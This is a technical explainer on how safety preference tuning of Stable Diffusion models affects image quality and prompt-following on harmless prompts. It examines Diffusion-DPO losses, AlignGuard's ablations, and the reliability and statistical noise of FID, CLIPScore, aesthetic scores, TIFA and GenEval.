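# Image quality and prompt-following costs of safety preference tuning in diffusion models

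## What does it mean for safety tuning to cost image quality?

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that generate a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The best-known openly released models are the Stable Diffusion family, and most research on making such models safe uses versions 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 and XL (SDXL). Their training data came from vast, lightly filtered crawls of the web, so they can also produce nudity, gore and hateful imagery, sometimes when the user did not ask for it. One remedy is safety preference tuning, in which developers collect pairs of images, one safe and one unsafe, and adjust the model's weights until it favours the safe kind. The model uses the same weights to generate harmless pictures, so the tuning may also make its images of a birthday cake or a red bicycle worse. Researchers have tried to measure whether this happens and how badly.

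### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training mixes real pictures with varying amounts of random noise, from a little to almost total. At step $t$ the noisy image is $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. A network called the denoiser receives the noisy image, the step number and the prompt, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which saves computation.

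A second network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into vectors and passes them to the denoiser. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, removing some noise each time. The early steps set the coarse composition and the later ones fill in detail (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, in their survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*).

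Samplers usually use classifier-free guidance. At every step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one. The sampler then adds $\omega$ times the prompted prediction to $(1-\omega)$ times the unprompted one. At $\omega = 1$ the result is the prompted prediction. Above 1, it moves past the prompted prediction, further from the unprompted one. According to the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), this strengthens the match with the prompt and typically reduces variety. Prompt-following therefore depends on the difference between two outputs of the same network, and fine-tuning that network can change either one.

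### Safety preference pairs

A safety preference pair consists of two images for one prompt, with the safe image marked as preferred and the unsafe one as rejected. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) produced such pairs automatically in *AlignGuard*, starting from 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. A language model wrote captions around each concept, then rewrote each caption to remove the harmful content. The image model being aligned generated an image from each caption, and the image from the cleaned caption became the preferred image for the original, unsafe caption. The dataset, CoProV2, contains 23,690 caption pairs, 15,690 of them for training.

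"Preferred" here means only that an image came from a cleaned caption, not that it is sharp, attractive or faithful to the scene. Liu and colleagues aimed for minimal differences between the two captions, but in their rewriting instruction they requested a "very positive" statement and even allowed the opposite of the original sentence. Two paired images can therefore differ in mood and setting as well as in the harmful detail.

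The labels also reflect someone's policy on what content is acceptable. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit with a dataset of 44,100 pairs for 1,000 simulated users. If a simulated user accepts a type of content, the unsafe image becomes the preferred one.

### The Diffusion-DPO loss

Liu and colleagues and Lei and colleagues both train with versions of Diffusion-DPO, which adapts direct preference optimization (DPO) to image models. DPO was developed for language models as a shortcut to an older procedure. That procedure trains a separate reward model on human choices, then tunes the generator to maximize reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the original model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* explains that the optimal solution is the original model's probabilities multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$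 and rescaled. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the tuned and original models' probabilities for an output, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared, so the DPO loss needs only the pairs and two copies of the generator.

Images pose a further difficulty, because the exact probability of a finished picture involves every path of denoising steps that could have led to it. Diffusion-DPO substitutes an upper bound on the loss that requires only one randomly chosen noise level per pair. At a single noise level, the log-probability ratio reduces to a difference between denoising errors:

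$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(\ell_\theta(x^+)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^+))-(\ell_\theta(x^-)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^-))\big]\Big)$$

Here $x^+$ is the preferred image and $x^-$ the rejected one. The term $\ell_\theta$ is the squared error of the model being trained when it predicts the noise added to an image, given the prompt, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is the same error for the reference model, a frozen copy. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Some versions also multiply $\beta$ by the number of steps and by a weight for the noise level.

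The first inner bracket is the change in denoising error on the preferred (safe) image since training began, and the second is the same change for the rejected (unsafe) image. Both start at zero, so the loss starts at about 0.69. It falls when the model gets better at denoising the safe image relative to the unsafe one.

The loss measures how far the model has changed from the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, in DPO generally, the loss could reward outputs the base model already favoured if there were no reference. The constant $\beta$ controls how far training can move the model from the reference. When $\beta$ is large, a small gap between the model's changes on the preferred and rejected images brings the loss near zero, so further training has little effect. A small $\beta$ allows larger departures but increases the risk of lost variety and unstable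 training.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. If the error on the safe image falls by 0.01 and the error on the unsafe image rises by 0.01, the outer bracket equals −0.02. If the errors instead rise by 0.01 and 0.03 respectively, the bracket and the loss are the same, but the model has become worse at denoising the safe image. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Stable Diffusion 1.5 when tuning for general human preferences, not safety. Both errors tended to rise during training, and the images got worse even though the gap between the errors widened as intended.

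The formula also has no separate term for benign prompts, those that ask for nothing harmful. The comparison with the reference covers only the prompts and images in the training set, so AlignGuard adds a second term for the cleaned captions.

### The alignment tax, and what to leave out of it

The phrase "alignment tax" was applied to language models before image generators. Askell and colleagues used it in 2021 for the worry that an aligned assistant would be less capable than the raw model. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used it for the drop in performance on some standard language benchmarks when GPT-3 was tuned on human feedback to produce InstructGPT. Lei and colleagues use it for the visual quality that image generators lose when safety methods are applied.

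For image generators, it is most useful to count only losses on benign prompts, relative to the base model, that the safety training itself causes. These losses can be hard to isolate because tuning changes several things at once. For example, Lei and colleagues' tuned SDXL, under its most permissive user profile, scored higher than the untuned SDXL on a model of human preferences and on predicted attractiveness. They attribute the gain to relaxing over-cautious constraints, but the untuned model had no safety tuning to relax. The gain more likely comes from something else in the training, such as the look of the new images, and could hide a real loss caused by the safety training.

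On an unsafe prompt, safety tuning is meant to make the model depart from the request. Lamba and colleagues write that a safely aligned model should refuse or alter such prompts, and a lower prompt-match score there is a success. Liu and colleagues tried using a black frame or a warning sign as the preferred image, the visual equivalent of a chatbot's refusal. Both left more unsafe output than the paired safe images did. With the paired images, the published samples keep the pose and layout of the unsafe picture and remove the offending part.

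Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, their paper on a method that adjusts prompts without retraining the model, give a lower bound on how much the image distribution must change to reduce risk. If a risk score runs from 0 to 1, expected risk on a prompt cannot fall by more than the total variation distance between the old and new image distributions, which is roughly the share of probability that has moved. To cut a prompt's risk from 0.5 to 0.1, a method must therefore move at least 40% of the probability. They call this a trade-off between safety and prompt alignment, and it is unavoidable on unsafe prompts. On a benign prompt, the risk is already close to zero, so the bound requires almost no change. Any substantial damage there must come from how the method works rather than from the reduction in risk itself.

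Strictly speaking, the cost of safety tuning is the damage it does to outputs for benign prompts. Researchers usually measure this damage on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. Liu and colleagues used 3,000 captions, and Lei and colleagues used 10,000.

A tuned model may handle ordinary captions well but refuse or alter harmless prompts that are close to unsafe ones. Liu and colleagues point out that a picture of a kitchen with knives is safe, while a picture of a threat with a knife is not. Lei and colleagues give the example of a medical teacher who needs accurate anatomy. This over-restriction is also a cost, but an average over everyday captions could easily miss it because few of them are near the boundary between safe and unsafe. That boundary is uncertain, and whether a changed image counts as protection or over-restriction depends on who is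 asking. One of Lei and colleagues' test prompts for self-harm describes a young man standing waist-deep in a cold river at twilight, with clenched fists and a look of defeat, but mentions no injury.

### How researchers score safety, and how the scores err

The most common measure of safety is inappropriate probability (IP), the share of images from unsafe prompts that automatic classifiers flag. The classifiers are Q16, which detects inappropriate content broadly, and NudeNet, which detects nudity. Liu and colleagues reduced Stable Diffusion 1.5's IP from 0.51 to 0.07 on the CoProV2 test prompts, and from 0.36 to 0.11 on I2P, a set of prompts written by people.

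Papers that test deliberate attacks often report an attack success rate (ASR) instead, which is the share of adversarial or unsafe prompts that still yield an unsafe image. Adversarial prompts are ones that an algorithm has optimized to look innocent but still produce unsafe images. Liu and colleagues report IP for their attack tests. Under one attack, Ring-A-Bell, IP rose to 0.67 for the base model but only to 0.12 for the tuned model.

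These numbers are less exact than they look. Ordinary COCO captions have an IP of 0.06 in Liu and colleagues' comparison of datasets, so a tuned model at 0.07 on unsafe prompts is already about as low as harmless material, and smaller differences probably mean little. Q16 and NudeNet also miss some unsafe content. Lei and colleagues note that these detectors' vocabulary is too limited for subjects such as propaganda, and add a vision-language model as a further judge. With that judge, I2P scores 0.782 and COCO 0.125, roughly double the values in Liu and colleagues' comparison, though the two teams may not have used the same generator. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of 6,432 risky prompts, reports that its detector significantly outperforms earlier ones, which implies that the earlier ones make considerable errors. Detectors can also be deliberately deceived. *Safe Image Generation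 via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes attacks that leave unsafe content plain to a viewer but shift the image's embedding away from a safety checker's reference concepts.

The same method can score very differently when different groups test it. Lei and colleagues re-tested AlignGuard under its earlier name, SafetyDPO, and measured an IP of 0.363 on CoProV2 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Liu and colleagues reported 0.07. The two groups' scores for the untuned model were much closer, at 0.432 and 0.51 respectively.

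A low IP can also come from a broken model, so a safety score means little without a quality score on benign prompts. Liu and colleagues applied UCE, a concept-erasure method, to all 723 concepts. The resulting model had an IP of 0.02 on CoProV2, better than AlignGuard's, but its CLIPScore, a measure of how well images match their prompts, fell from 33.52 to 3.06 on COCO captions. The same model still had an IP of 0.25 on I2P, which may reflect the classifiers more than the images.

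Much of the evidence on side effects comes from methods other than preference tuning. Concept erasure involves editing or fine-tuning a model so that it can no longer generate a named concept, usually without a preferred image to replace it. Text-encoder tuning changes the network that encodes the prompt and leaves the denoiser unchanged.

The reported losses from preference tuning on benign prompts are often small, but they can depend on the metric. When Lei and colleagues re-tested AlignGuard on SDXL, CLIPScore barely changed, from 36.04 to 36.13, while the score from a model that predicts how attractive people find an image fell from 5.90 to 5.37. Someone who saw only the CLIPScore results would conclude that the tuning did no harm. A small reported loss may therefore mean that safety tuning did little harm to the images, or that the test was insensitive to the harm it did.

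## What do FID, CLIPScore, aesthetic scores and compositional tests each detect?

Most claims that a safety method leaves harmless images intact are based on FID and CLIPScore. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists the quality measurements published for twelve safety methods, including AlignGuard. Eleven have a published FID and eleven a published CLIPScore, mostly measured on COCO captions. For STEREO, a concept-erasure method, both were measured on unsafe prompts, where the method is supposed to change the image.

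### FID and the choice of reference images

The Fréchet Inception Distance compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into 2,048 numbers, its features, and FID compares the mean and covariance of those features in the two sets. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, a benchmark for safety methods, give the formula:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

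Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the features of the reference images, usually real photographs, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those of the generated images. The formula gives the exact distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. If the features are not Gaussian, it ignores any differences beyond their mean and covariance.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If photographs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on this feature, generated images with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 have an FID of 1. Generated images with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 have an FID of 0.25, because they vary too little. FID therefore rises both when the general look of the images shifts and when they become more alike, and we can't tell from the total which happened.

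FID's formula does not include the prompt, so swapping the images a model generated for a bus caption and a giraffe caption would not change the score.

FID is also too high when the sets are small. If two sets of $n$ images come from the same model, the true distance is zero, but their average features still differ by chance. A feature with variance 1 adds $2/n$ to the first term on average, so 2,048 such features add 4.1 with 1,000 images per set and 0.41 with 10,000. Real Inception features do not all have variance 1, so these figures show only how the error shrinks as $n$ grows. The covariance term adds its own error, and the estimated covariance matrix cannot have full rank with fewer than 2,049 images.

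The choice of reference set matters as much as the sample size. FID against real photographs measures how photographic a set of images looks, whereas FID against the base model's own images measures how much the safety method changed them. *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) uses the second comparison. Its method tunes the text encoder, not the denoiser, to move the embeddings of unsafe prompts while holding those of safe prompts in place. The paper tests Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its tuned version on 1,000 safe prompts from each of three collections, using the same seeds (the numbers that fix the starting noise) for both models. It reports FID between the two sets of images and LPIPS between the two images in each pair. LPIPS measures how far apart two images are in the features computed by a recognition network, and is zero for identical images.

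On COCO captions, SafeText had an LPIPS of 0.218 and an FID of 28.4. Of the concept-erasure methods, ESD had an LPIPS of 0.502 and an FID of 47.2, and MACE had an LPIPS of 0.522 and an FID of 53.9. SafeText kept its lead on all three prompt collections, with LPIPS between 0.206 and 0.218, although its training prompts came from only one of them, the prompt-sharing site Civitai. On five other image generators, its LPIPS ranged from 0.129 to 0.344.

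This is the right way to measure preservation, but preservation is not the same as quality. Hu and colleagues' comparison includes Stable Diffusion 2.1 as an "alignment method", treating it as a safely retrained version of 1.4. On COCO, it has the worst LPIPS (0.640) and the worst FID (60.2) of all the methods. Yet it follows prompts better than version 1.4, scoring 0.50 against 0.42 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt names (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023, *GenEval*). LPIPS can rise whether a dog has turned its head or disappeared from the image, so an LPIPS of 0.5 would be easier to interpret alongside the LPIPS between two images that the base model makes from different seeds.

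### How a safety method can improve FID

*Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used real photographs as the reference. Its embedding sanitizer, a small network placed after the text encoder, scores each prompt token for harmfulness and subtracts a correction in proportion to that score. On 5,000 COCO captions and 5,000 real images, the sanitizer slightly improved Stable Diffusion 1.4's FID, from 25.15 to 24.56, but worsened its CLIPScore, from 31.31 to 31.00.

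A safety-tuned model can have a better FID than the base model because the base model's images also differ from photographs. Any change that moves the average look or variety of the images closer to the reference set lowers FID, whether or not the images still suit their prompts. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, ESD had the best FID of any method (24.38) and the worst CLIPScore (29.25). One plausible explanation is that a safety method weakens the prompt's influence on the image, much as lower guidance would, which restores variety but worsens prompt-following. A gap as small as 0.59 on one set of 5,000 images could also be chance.

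The sanitizer's test was also easy, because its prompts resembled those used in training. The training included a term that keeps the embeddings of harmless prompts unchanged, and those prompts were captions from the COCO training set. The test captions came from the COCO validation set, so the test could miss changes to other kinds of harmless prompts.

### CLIPScore

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned images so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings. CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between the two:

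$$\text{CLIPScore}(I,T)=\frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}$$

$f_I(I)$ is the embedding of the image and $f_T(T)$ that of the prompt, and most papers multiply the result by 100. Unlike FID, CLIPScore depends on the prompt. It falls sharply when the subject disappears from the image, as it did for the broken UCE model that scored 3.06. But each embedding is a single vector for the whole image or prompt, so details such as a number may barely change it.

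Ghosh and colleagues compared CLIPScore and GenEval with human judgments, using 6,000 annotations on 1,200 images. They converted CLIPScore to right or wrong using the threshold that agreed best with the annotators for each type of prompt, which favors CLIPScore. Overall, CLIPScore agreed with the annotators 80% of the time and GenEval 83%, while annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On counting prompts, CLIPScore's agreement was 22 percentage points lower than GenEval's. CLIPScore was also nearly the same for two generators that differed widely in counting. IF-XL drew the right number of objects in 66% of images and scored 36.5, while SDXL did so in 39% and scored 36.7.

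CLIPScore also has difficulty with word order, since "a brown dog and a black cat" and "a black dog and a brown cat" contain the same words and may have similar embeddings. The evidence here is more mixed. On prompts that give two objects different colours, CLIPScore's chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.47, slightly below GenEval's 0.49 (agreement between two people was 0.65). But many of the failed images probably lack one of the objects, which CLIPScore can detect, so this result does not show that it detects swapped colours.

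Stable Diffusion's text encoders are also CLIP models, so the generator and the metric may share blind spots. Qiu and colleagues trained their sanitizer on random strings of words because they considered current image models largely insensitive to word order. If the encoder gives two differently ordered prompts nearly the same vector, the denoiser produces nearly the same picture for both, and a CLIPScore computed with a similar encoder would be high for both.

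CLIPScore does no better outside everyday scenes. In *GenExam*, a 2025 benchmark of pictures that require subject knowledge, five experts graded 250 images, and CLIPScore failed to identify which were correct. Yousaf and colleagues base their case against safety-tuned models on a similar gap, where CLIPScore barely changes while scores on a question-based test fall.

### One model, three sets of scores

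FID and CLIPScore don't have a fixed scale across papers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are nearly the same model. Ghosh and colleagues scored them at 0.42 and 0.43 on GenEval, and Yousaf and colleagues give both a CLIPScore of 26.5. But three safety papers report very different values for their untuned models on COCO captions.

| Measured by | Base model | Generated images | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
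| Liu and colleagues | 1.5 | 3,000 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 | 5,000 | 25.15 | 31.31 |
| Yousaf and colleagues | 1.4 | 10,000 | 17.23 | 26.5 |

FID falls as the number of images rises, as expected from small-sample error. That error is roughly proportional to $1/n$, which allows a rough check. If sample size alone explained the drop from 25.15 at 5,000 images to 17.23 at 10,000, the error would be about 15.8 at 5,000 images and 7.9 at 10,000, leaving a plausible underlying FID of about 9.3. The same calculation for the drop from 69.77 at 3,000 images to 25.15 at 5,000 gives an error of about 112 at 3,000 images and an impossible underlying FID of about −42. Something else must differ between those two results, perhaps the reference photographs, image size or sampler settings.

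The gap between CLIPScores of 33.52 and 26.5 most likely comes from the use of different CLIP models. The original metric used ViT-B/32, but many other versions now exist, each with its own typical range of cosines. Ghosh and colleagues compared several and chose the much larger ViT-H/14 because it agreed best with human judgments. The gap is larger than the loss from the most damaging method in Yousaf and colleagues' comparison, a retrained text encoder called Safe-CLIP, which lowered the score from 26.5 to 22.3. Comparing a safety-tuned model from one paper with a base model from another could therefore show a large loss or gain that doesn't exist.

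A drop is meaningful only if the same team also scored the base model with the same images, reference set and CLIP version. The size of a drop is hard to compare across CLIP versions, because half a point on one may not equal half a point on another.

### Aesthetic scores and preference reward models

The usual aesthetic score comes from the LAION predictor, a small network that rates an image from its CLIP embedding. *ReNO*, a 2024 paper on improving images by adjusting their starting noise, points out that this predictor never receives the prompt, so an attractive picture of the wrong animal scores as well as one of the right animal. The aesthetic score can detect changes in style, lighting and finish that CLIPScore barely registers, which may be why it fell in Lei and colleagues' re-test of AlignGuard on SDXL while CLIPScore held steady. But the score will also rise when a model's pictures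 become glossier, even if the model has stopped following prompts.

Preference reward models, such as PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, take the prompt into account. They are trained on people's rankings of two or more images made from the same prompt, and they give each image a single score meant to reproduce those rankings. Of these metrics, they come closest to measuring what users care about. Ghosh and colleagues object that the score mixes attractiveness, realism and match to the prompt. If safety tuning makes a model less likely to draw the right number of objects but its new training images are prettier, the two effects can cancel out and the score stays the same.

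### Tests that check the contents of the image

Compositional tests split the prompt into separate claims and check each one. TIFA does this with questions. A language model reads the prompt and writes questions with known answers, such as how many dogs there are or what colour the vase is. A visual question answering (VQA) model, which takes an image and a question and returns an answer, then looks at the generated picture. The score for the image is the share of questions it answers as expected:

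$$\text{TIFA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

$a_i$ is the expected answer to question $i$, and $\hat a_i$ is the VQA model's answer. The benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, about 6.3 per prompt. Two possible answers are offered for 17,226 questions and the other 8,603 are multiple choice, so a model that generated irrelevant images would still score well above zero by chance.

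GenEval has 553 prompts, which Ghosh and colleagues made by filling templates with objects, numbers, colours and positions. The prompts cover single objects (80), pairs of objects (99), counts from two to four (80), colours (94), relative positions (100) and two objects with different colours (100). An object detector finds the objects in each image. For counting prompts, the number of detections must equal the number requested. For colours, GenEval cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and uses a CLIP model to choose among colour names. For positions, it compares the centres of the boxes around the objects. An image passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt, and the overall score is the average of the six category scores.

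T2I-CompBench also tests attributes, relations and combinations of them, and T2I-CompBench++ is its enlarged version. DPG-Bench uses long, detailed prompts and checks the details with a VQA model. Long prompts are a problem for older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose CLIP text encoder accepts only 77 tokens. The denoiser never receives anything past that limit, so safety tuning cannot be the reason those details are missing from the image.

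### How the automatic judges err

Each of these tests relies on another model to score the images. GenEval's detector has trouble with overlapping objects of the same kind, and holes in an object can cause errors in its colour check. The detector was also trained on photographs and recognises clip art poorly. This matters for safety tuning because, if the preferred images in the training pairs look more illustrated, the tuned model may drift towards that style, and the detector may then reject images that a person would accept.

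Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, found that such errors have grown as generators have changed, which they call benchmark drift. They had three people judge each of 553 images from eight generators. GenEval's score was 17.7 points below the human score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a 2025 Google model, 3.1 points below it for SDXL and 2.4 points above it for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Drift is therefore a modest problem for the older models used in most safety research, but errors with opposite signs add up when two models are compared. SDXL led Stable Diffusion 2.1 by 8.7 points on GenEval and by 14.1 points in the human judgments.

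Human scores also depend on the procedure. People judged 57% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images correct in the original GenEval study, but 42.5% in Kamath and colleagues' study. Annotators in the original study listed objects, counts and colours and rated the match from 1 to 4, while those in Kamath and colleagues' study answered yes or no.

The newest systems score close to the maximum on GenEval. *RAISE*, a 2026 method that generates and revises images repeatedly, reached 0.94 overall and 0.95 on counting. GenEval's detector marked 227 images from *EPIC*, another 2026 method, as failures, but GPT-5.5 classified 190 of them as correct in a second check. That check covered only the failures, so it didn't measure how many wrong images the detector passed, and GPT-5.5 can also make mistakes.

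GenEval can detect a large drop in Stable Diffusion 1.4's counting ability, where the model scores about 35%. The model scores only 1% on positions and 7% on two objects with two colours, so a safety method could destroy either ability without a visible drop. This problem is worse on GenEval 2, the replacement benchmark, which has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each. People judged only 2.5% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images and 4.3% of SDXL's entirely correct. The share of individual elements they judged correct is more informative, at 33.7% and 45.3%. Soft-TIFA estimates this share automatically by averaging a visual question answering (VQA) model's confidence in each element. It gave 40.8 and 50.1, which are too high but rank the two models correctly.

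VQA judges have flaws too. *DynEval*, a 2026 paper that promotes a rival evaluator, shows cases where TIFA and DPG-Bench score the meaning of an image wrongly, though its examples are hand-picked. Some prompts are also impossible to judge, such as one Kamath and colleagues cite from T2I-CompBench about the complex flavours of an aged wine. In *Generation Navigator*, a 2026 study of an image-generating agent, a multimodal model used as a reviewer agreed with people on about 70% of image pairs where both had a preference, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

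Switching to a better judge again makes new scores incomparable with old ones. Yousaf and colleagues replaced BLIP-2, TIFA's older VQA model, with one they name as Qwen-3-32B. Kamath and colleagues found that VQA judges do best on generators released before them, so a recent judge should suit Stable Diffusion 1.4 well. But the untuned model's score of 76.3 from this judge can't be compared with TIFA scores from BLIP-2.

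### How large a drop must be to count

Even a perfect judge would leave the problem of chance. Suppose that a model draws the right number of objects in 37% of images, and a team tests it with GenEval's 80 counting prompts, one image each. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the one that endless testing would give, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.37\times 0.63}{80}}\approx 0.054$$

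or 5.4 points. For the difference between two models tested independently, it is 5.4 times $\sqrt2$, or 7.6 points. A fall of 2.5 points on this test amounts to two images.

Yousaf and colleagues report a fall of exactly this size in the counting score, from 36.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 34.4 for their own method, which tunes the text encoder. The percentages fit 118 and 110 correct images out of 320, so they apparently followed GenEval's standard practice of generating four images per prompt. If all 320 images were independent, the standard error would be 2.7 points for each score and 3.8 for the difference. Images from the same prompt are not quite independent, because some prompts, such as two cars, may be consistently easier than others, such as four forks. With an assumed correlation of 0.3 between images from the same prompt, the variance grows by a factor of $1+3\times0.3=1.9$,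 and the standard error of the difference is about 5.3 points. The reported fall may be real, but these totals are not enough to establish that. In the same comparison, SLD, a safety method that steers the sampler without changing the model's weights, raised the counting score by 3.1 points, though there is little reason to think it improved the model's ability to count.

Generating more images per prompt reduces the noise from seeds, but not the noise from having a small number of prompts. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a 2026 paper on newer generators, estimated seed noise at 1.3 points for one model and 2.4 for another with one image per prompt, and at 0.6 and 1.2 with four.

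TIFA is far more precise, but its 25,829 questions are not independent. The questions about one prompt all concern the same image, so if a dog is missing, those about its colour and position fail together. At a score of 76.3%, the standard error would be 0.26 points if every question were independent, and 0.67 if all the questions about an image succeeded or failed together, leaving only 4,081 independent observations. A correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same image gives 0.43, or about 0.6 for the difference between two models. A fall of four or five points is therefore well beyond chance, while one of less than a point is doubtful.

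TIFA's category scores need more caution. The published "shape" scores are consistent with a total of only about 69 questions, which implies a standard error of about 6 points. RECE, a concept-erasure method, appears to raise the base model's shape score from 58.0 to 66.7, but that is a gain of only six correct answers.

A team can reduce the noise without generating more images by giving both models the same prompts and seeds and comparing the images in pairs. Hard prompts are hard for both models, so much of the variation cancels. If the two models' results have correlation $r$, pairing multiplies the standard error of the difference by $\sqrt{1-r}$. The standard error of 7.6 points for 80 counting prompts falls to 5.4 at $r=0.5$ and 2.4 at $r=0.9$. The gain is largest for methods that barely alter harmless images. It is smaller when a method redraws the whole scene from the same seed,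 because the two models' results then share little beyond the difficulty of the prompt.

Yousaf and colleagues did use one fixed seed for every method, but this helps only if they also count the pairs in which the verdict changed. Suppose the net loss of eight images came from eight that turned from right to wrong and none that turned the other way. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. If instead 30 images got worse and 22 got better, the net loss and the benchmark scores would be the same, but the standard error would be about 2.3 points, so chance could easily explain the 2.5-point fall.

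## Why would training on safety preferences change harmless images?

Safety tuning does not need to change a picture of a red bicycle, because that prompt already carries almost no risk. If the picture does change, there are four likely causes: preferred images that do not match their prompts, a loss that measures only the difference in how well the model fits preferred and rejected images, weights shared between harmful and harmless images, and flaws in the training images. Researchers have tested some of these causes more directly than others, often on models tuned for general human preferences rather than safety. Most of the evidence from safety tuning itself comes from AlignGuard's ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time.

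### AlignGuard's two loss terms

For each pair in AlignGuard's training data, let $p^U$ be the unsafe caption and $p^S$ the cleaned one, and let $x^U$ and $x^S$ be their images. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^+,x^-,p)$ is the Diffusion-DPO loss for prompt $p$, then Liu and colleagues minimize the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^S,x^U,p^U),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^S,x^U,p^S)$$

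$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ treats the safe image as the preferred one for the unsafe caption. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages images that do not follow the prompt and could weaken the model in general, so they add $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$, which uses the cleaned caption as its prompt. The safe image fits that caption, so this term rewards prompt-following.

Both terms favor $x^S$ over $x^U$. A model could therefore lower both by getting better at denoising images that resemble $x^S$ and worse at denoising images that resemble $x^U$, whatever the prompt. That shift would carry over to harmless prompts. The only harmless prompts in the training data are the cleaned captions, each of which began as a description of a harmful scene.

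Training leaves the original weights fixed and adds a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of extra weights. In a layer with weight matrix $W$ and input $x$, the LoRA changes the output from $Wx$ to $Wx+BAx$. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns them into the correction added to $Wx$. AlignGuard uses $r=4$. It trains one LoRA for each of the seven harm categories, then merges them into one.

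### Preferred images that do not fit the prompt

One sample caption in Liu and colleagues' instructions describes a silver gun gleaming on a darkened table in a moonlit room. Their rewriting instruction forbids synonyms and indirect references to the harmful content, so the rewriter might produce a vase of flowers on a sunlit table. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ would then train the model to draw flowers and daylight for a prompt that mentions neither. This pair alone doesn't show that "gun" is the word to override, because the rewrite also drops "silver", "darkened" and "moonlit". Over thousands of pairs, the model should learn which words are harmful. But gloomy words often appear beside them, so the model may also learn to give those words less weight in harmless prompts.

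No experiment isolates this effect, but an ablation by Liu and colleagues comes close. They retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different preferred images, then measured IP on unsafe prompts and the other two scores on COCO captions.

| Training setup | IP | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Paired safe image | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| Paired safe image, without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ | 0.16 | 74.82 | 30.78 |
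| Warning sign | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Black image | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |

Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$, CLIPScore fell by 2.74 points instead of 1.20, and FID rose by 5.05 instead of 1.19. (The paper's text mistakenly describes the change as a lower FID and a higher CLIPScore.) We would expect these larger changes if training on mismatched images weakens prompt-following and training on matched ones restores part of it. However, removing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ also made the model less safe, which makes sense because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ also trains the model to reject the same unsafe image. The two runs therefore differ in how much safety training they received, as well as in how well the preferred images fit their prompts.

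The warning-sign result is also consistent with this explanation. Liu and colleagues placed the sign over the unsafe image, so the preferred image could still show much of what the prompt described. The model tuned on these images had the best FID and CLIPScore of the four tuned models. A black image shows nothing the prompt described, and tuning on black images worsened FID the most, perhaps because the model's pictures of ordinary scenes became darker or emptier.

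The smaller gaps in this table may not be reliable. The warning sign's CLIPScore is 0.73 points higher than the paired image's, but in the same paper, merging the LoRAs with 100 prompts instead of 50 lowered CLIPScore by 1.02 points, from 33.34 to 32.32. A separate test of $\beta$ includes the default of 5,000, which should reproduce the main result, but it gives an IP of 0.16 instead of 0.07. The drop of 1.54 points without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ and the black image's FID are harder to dismiss.

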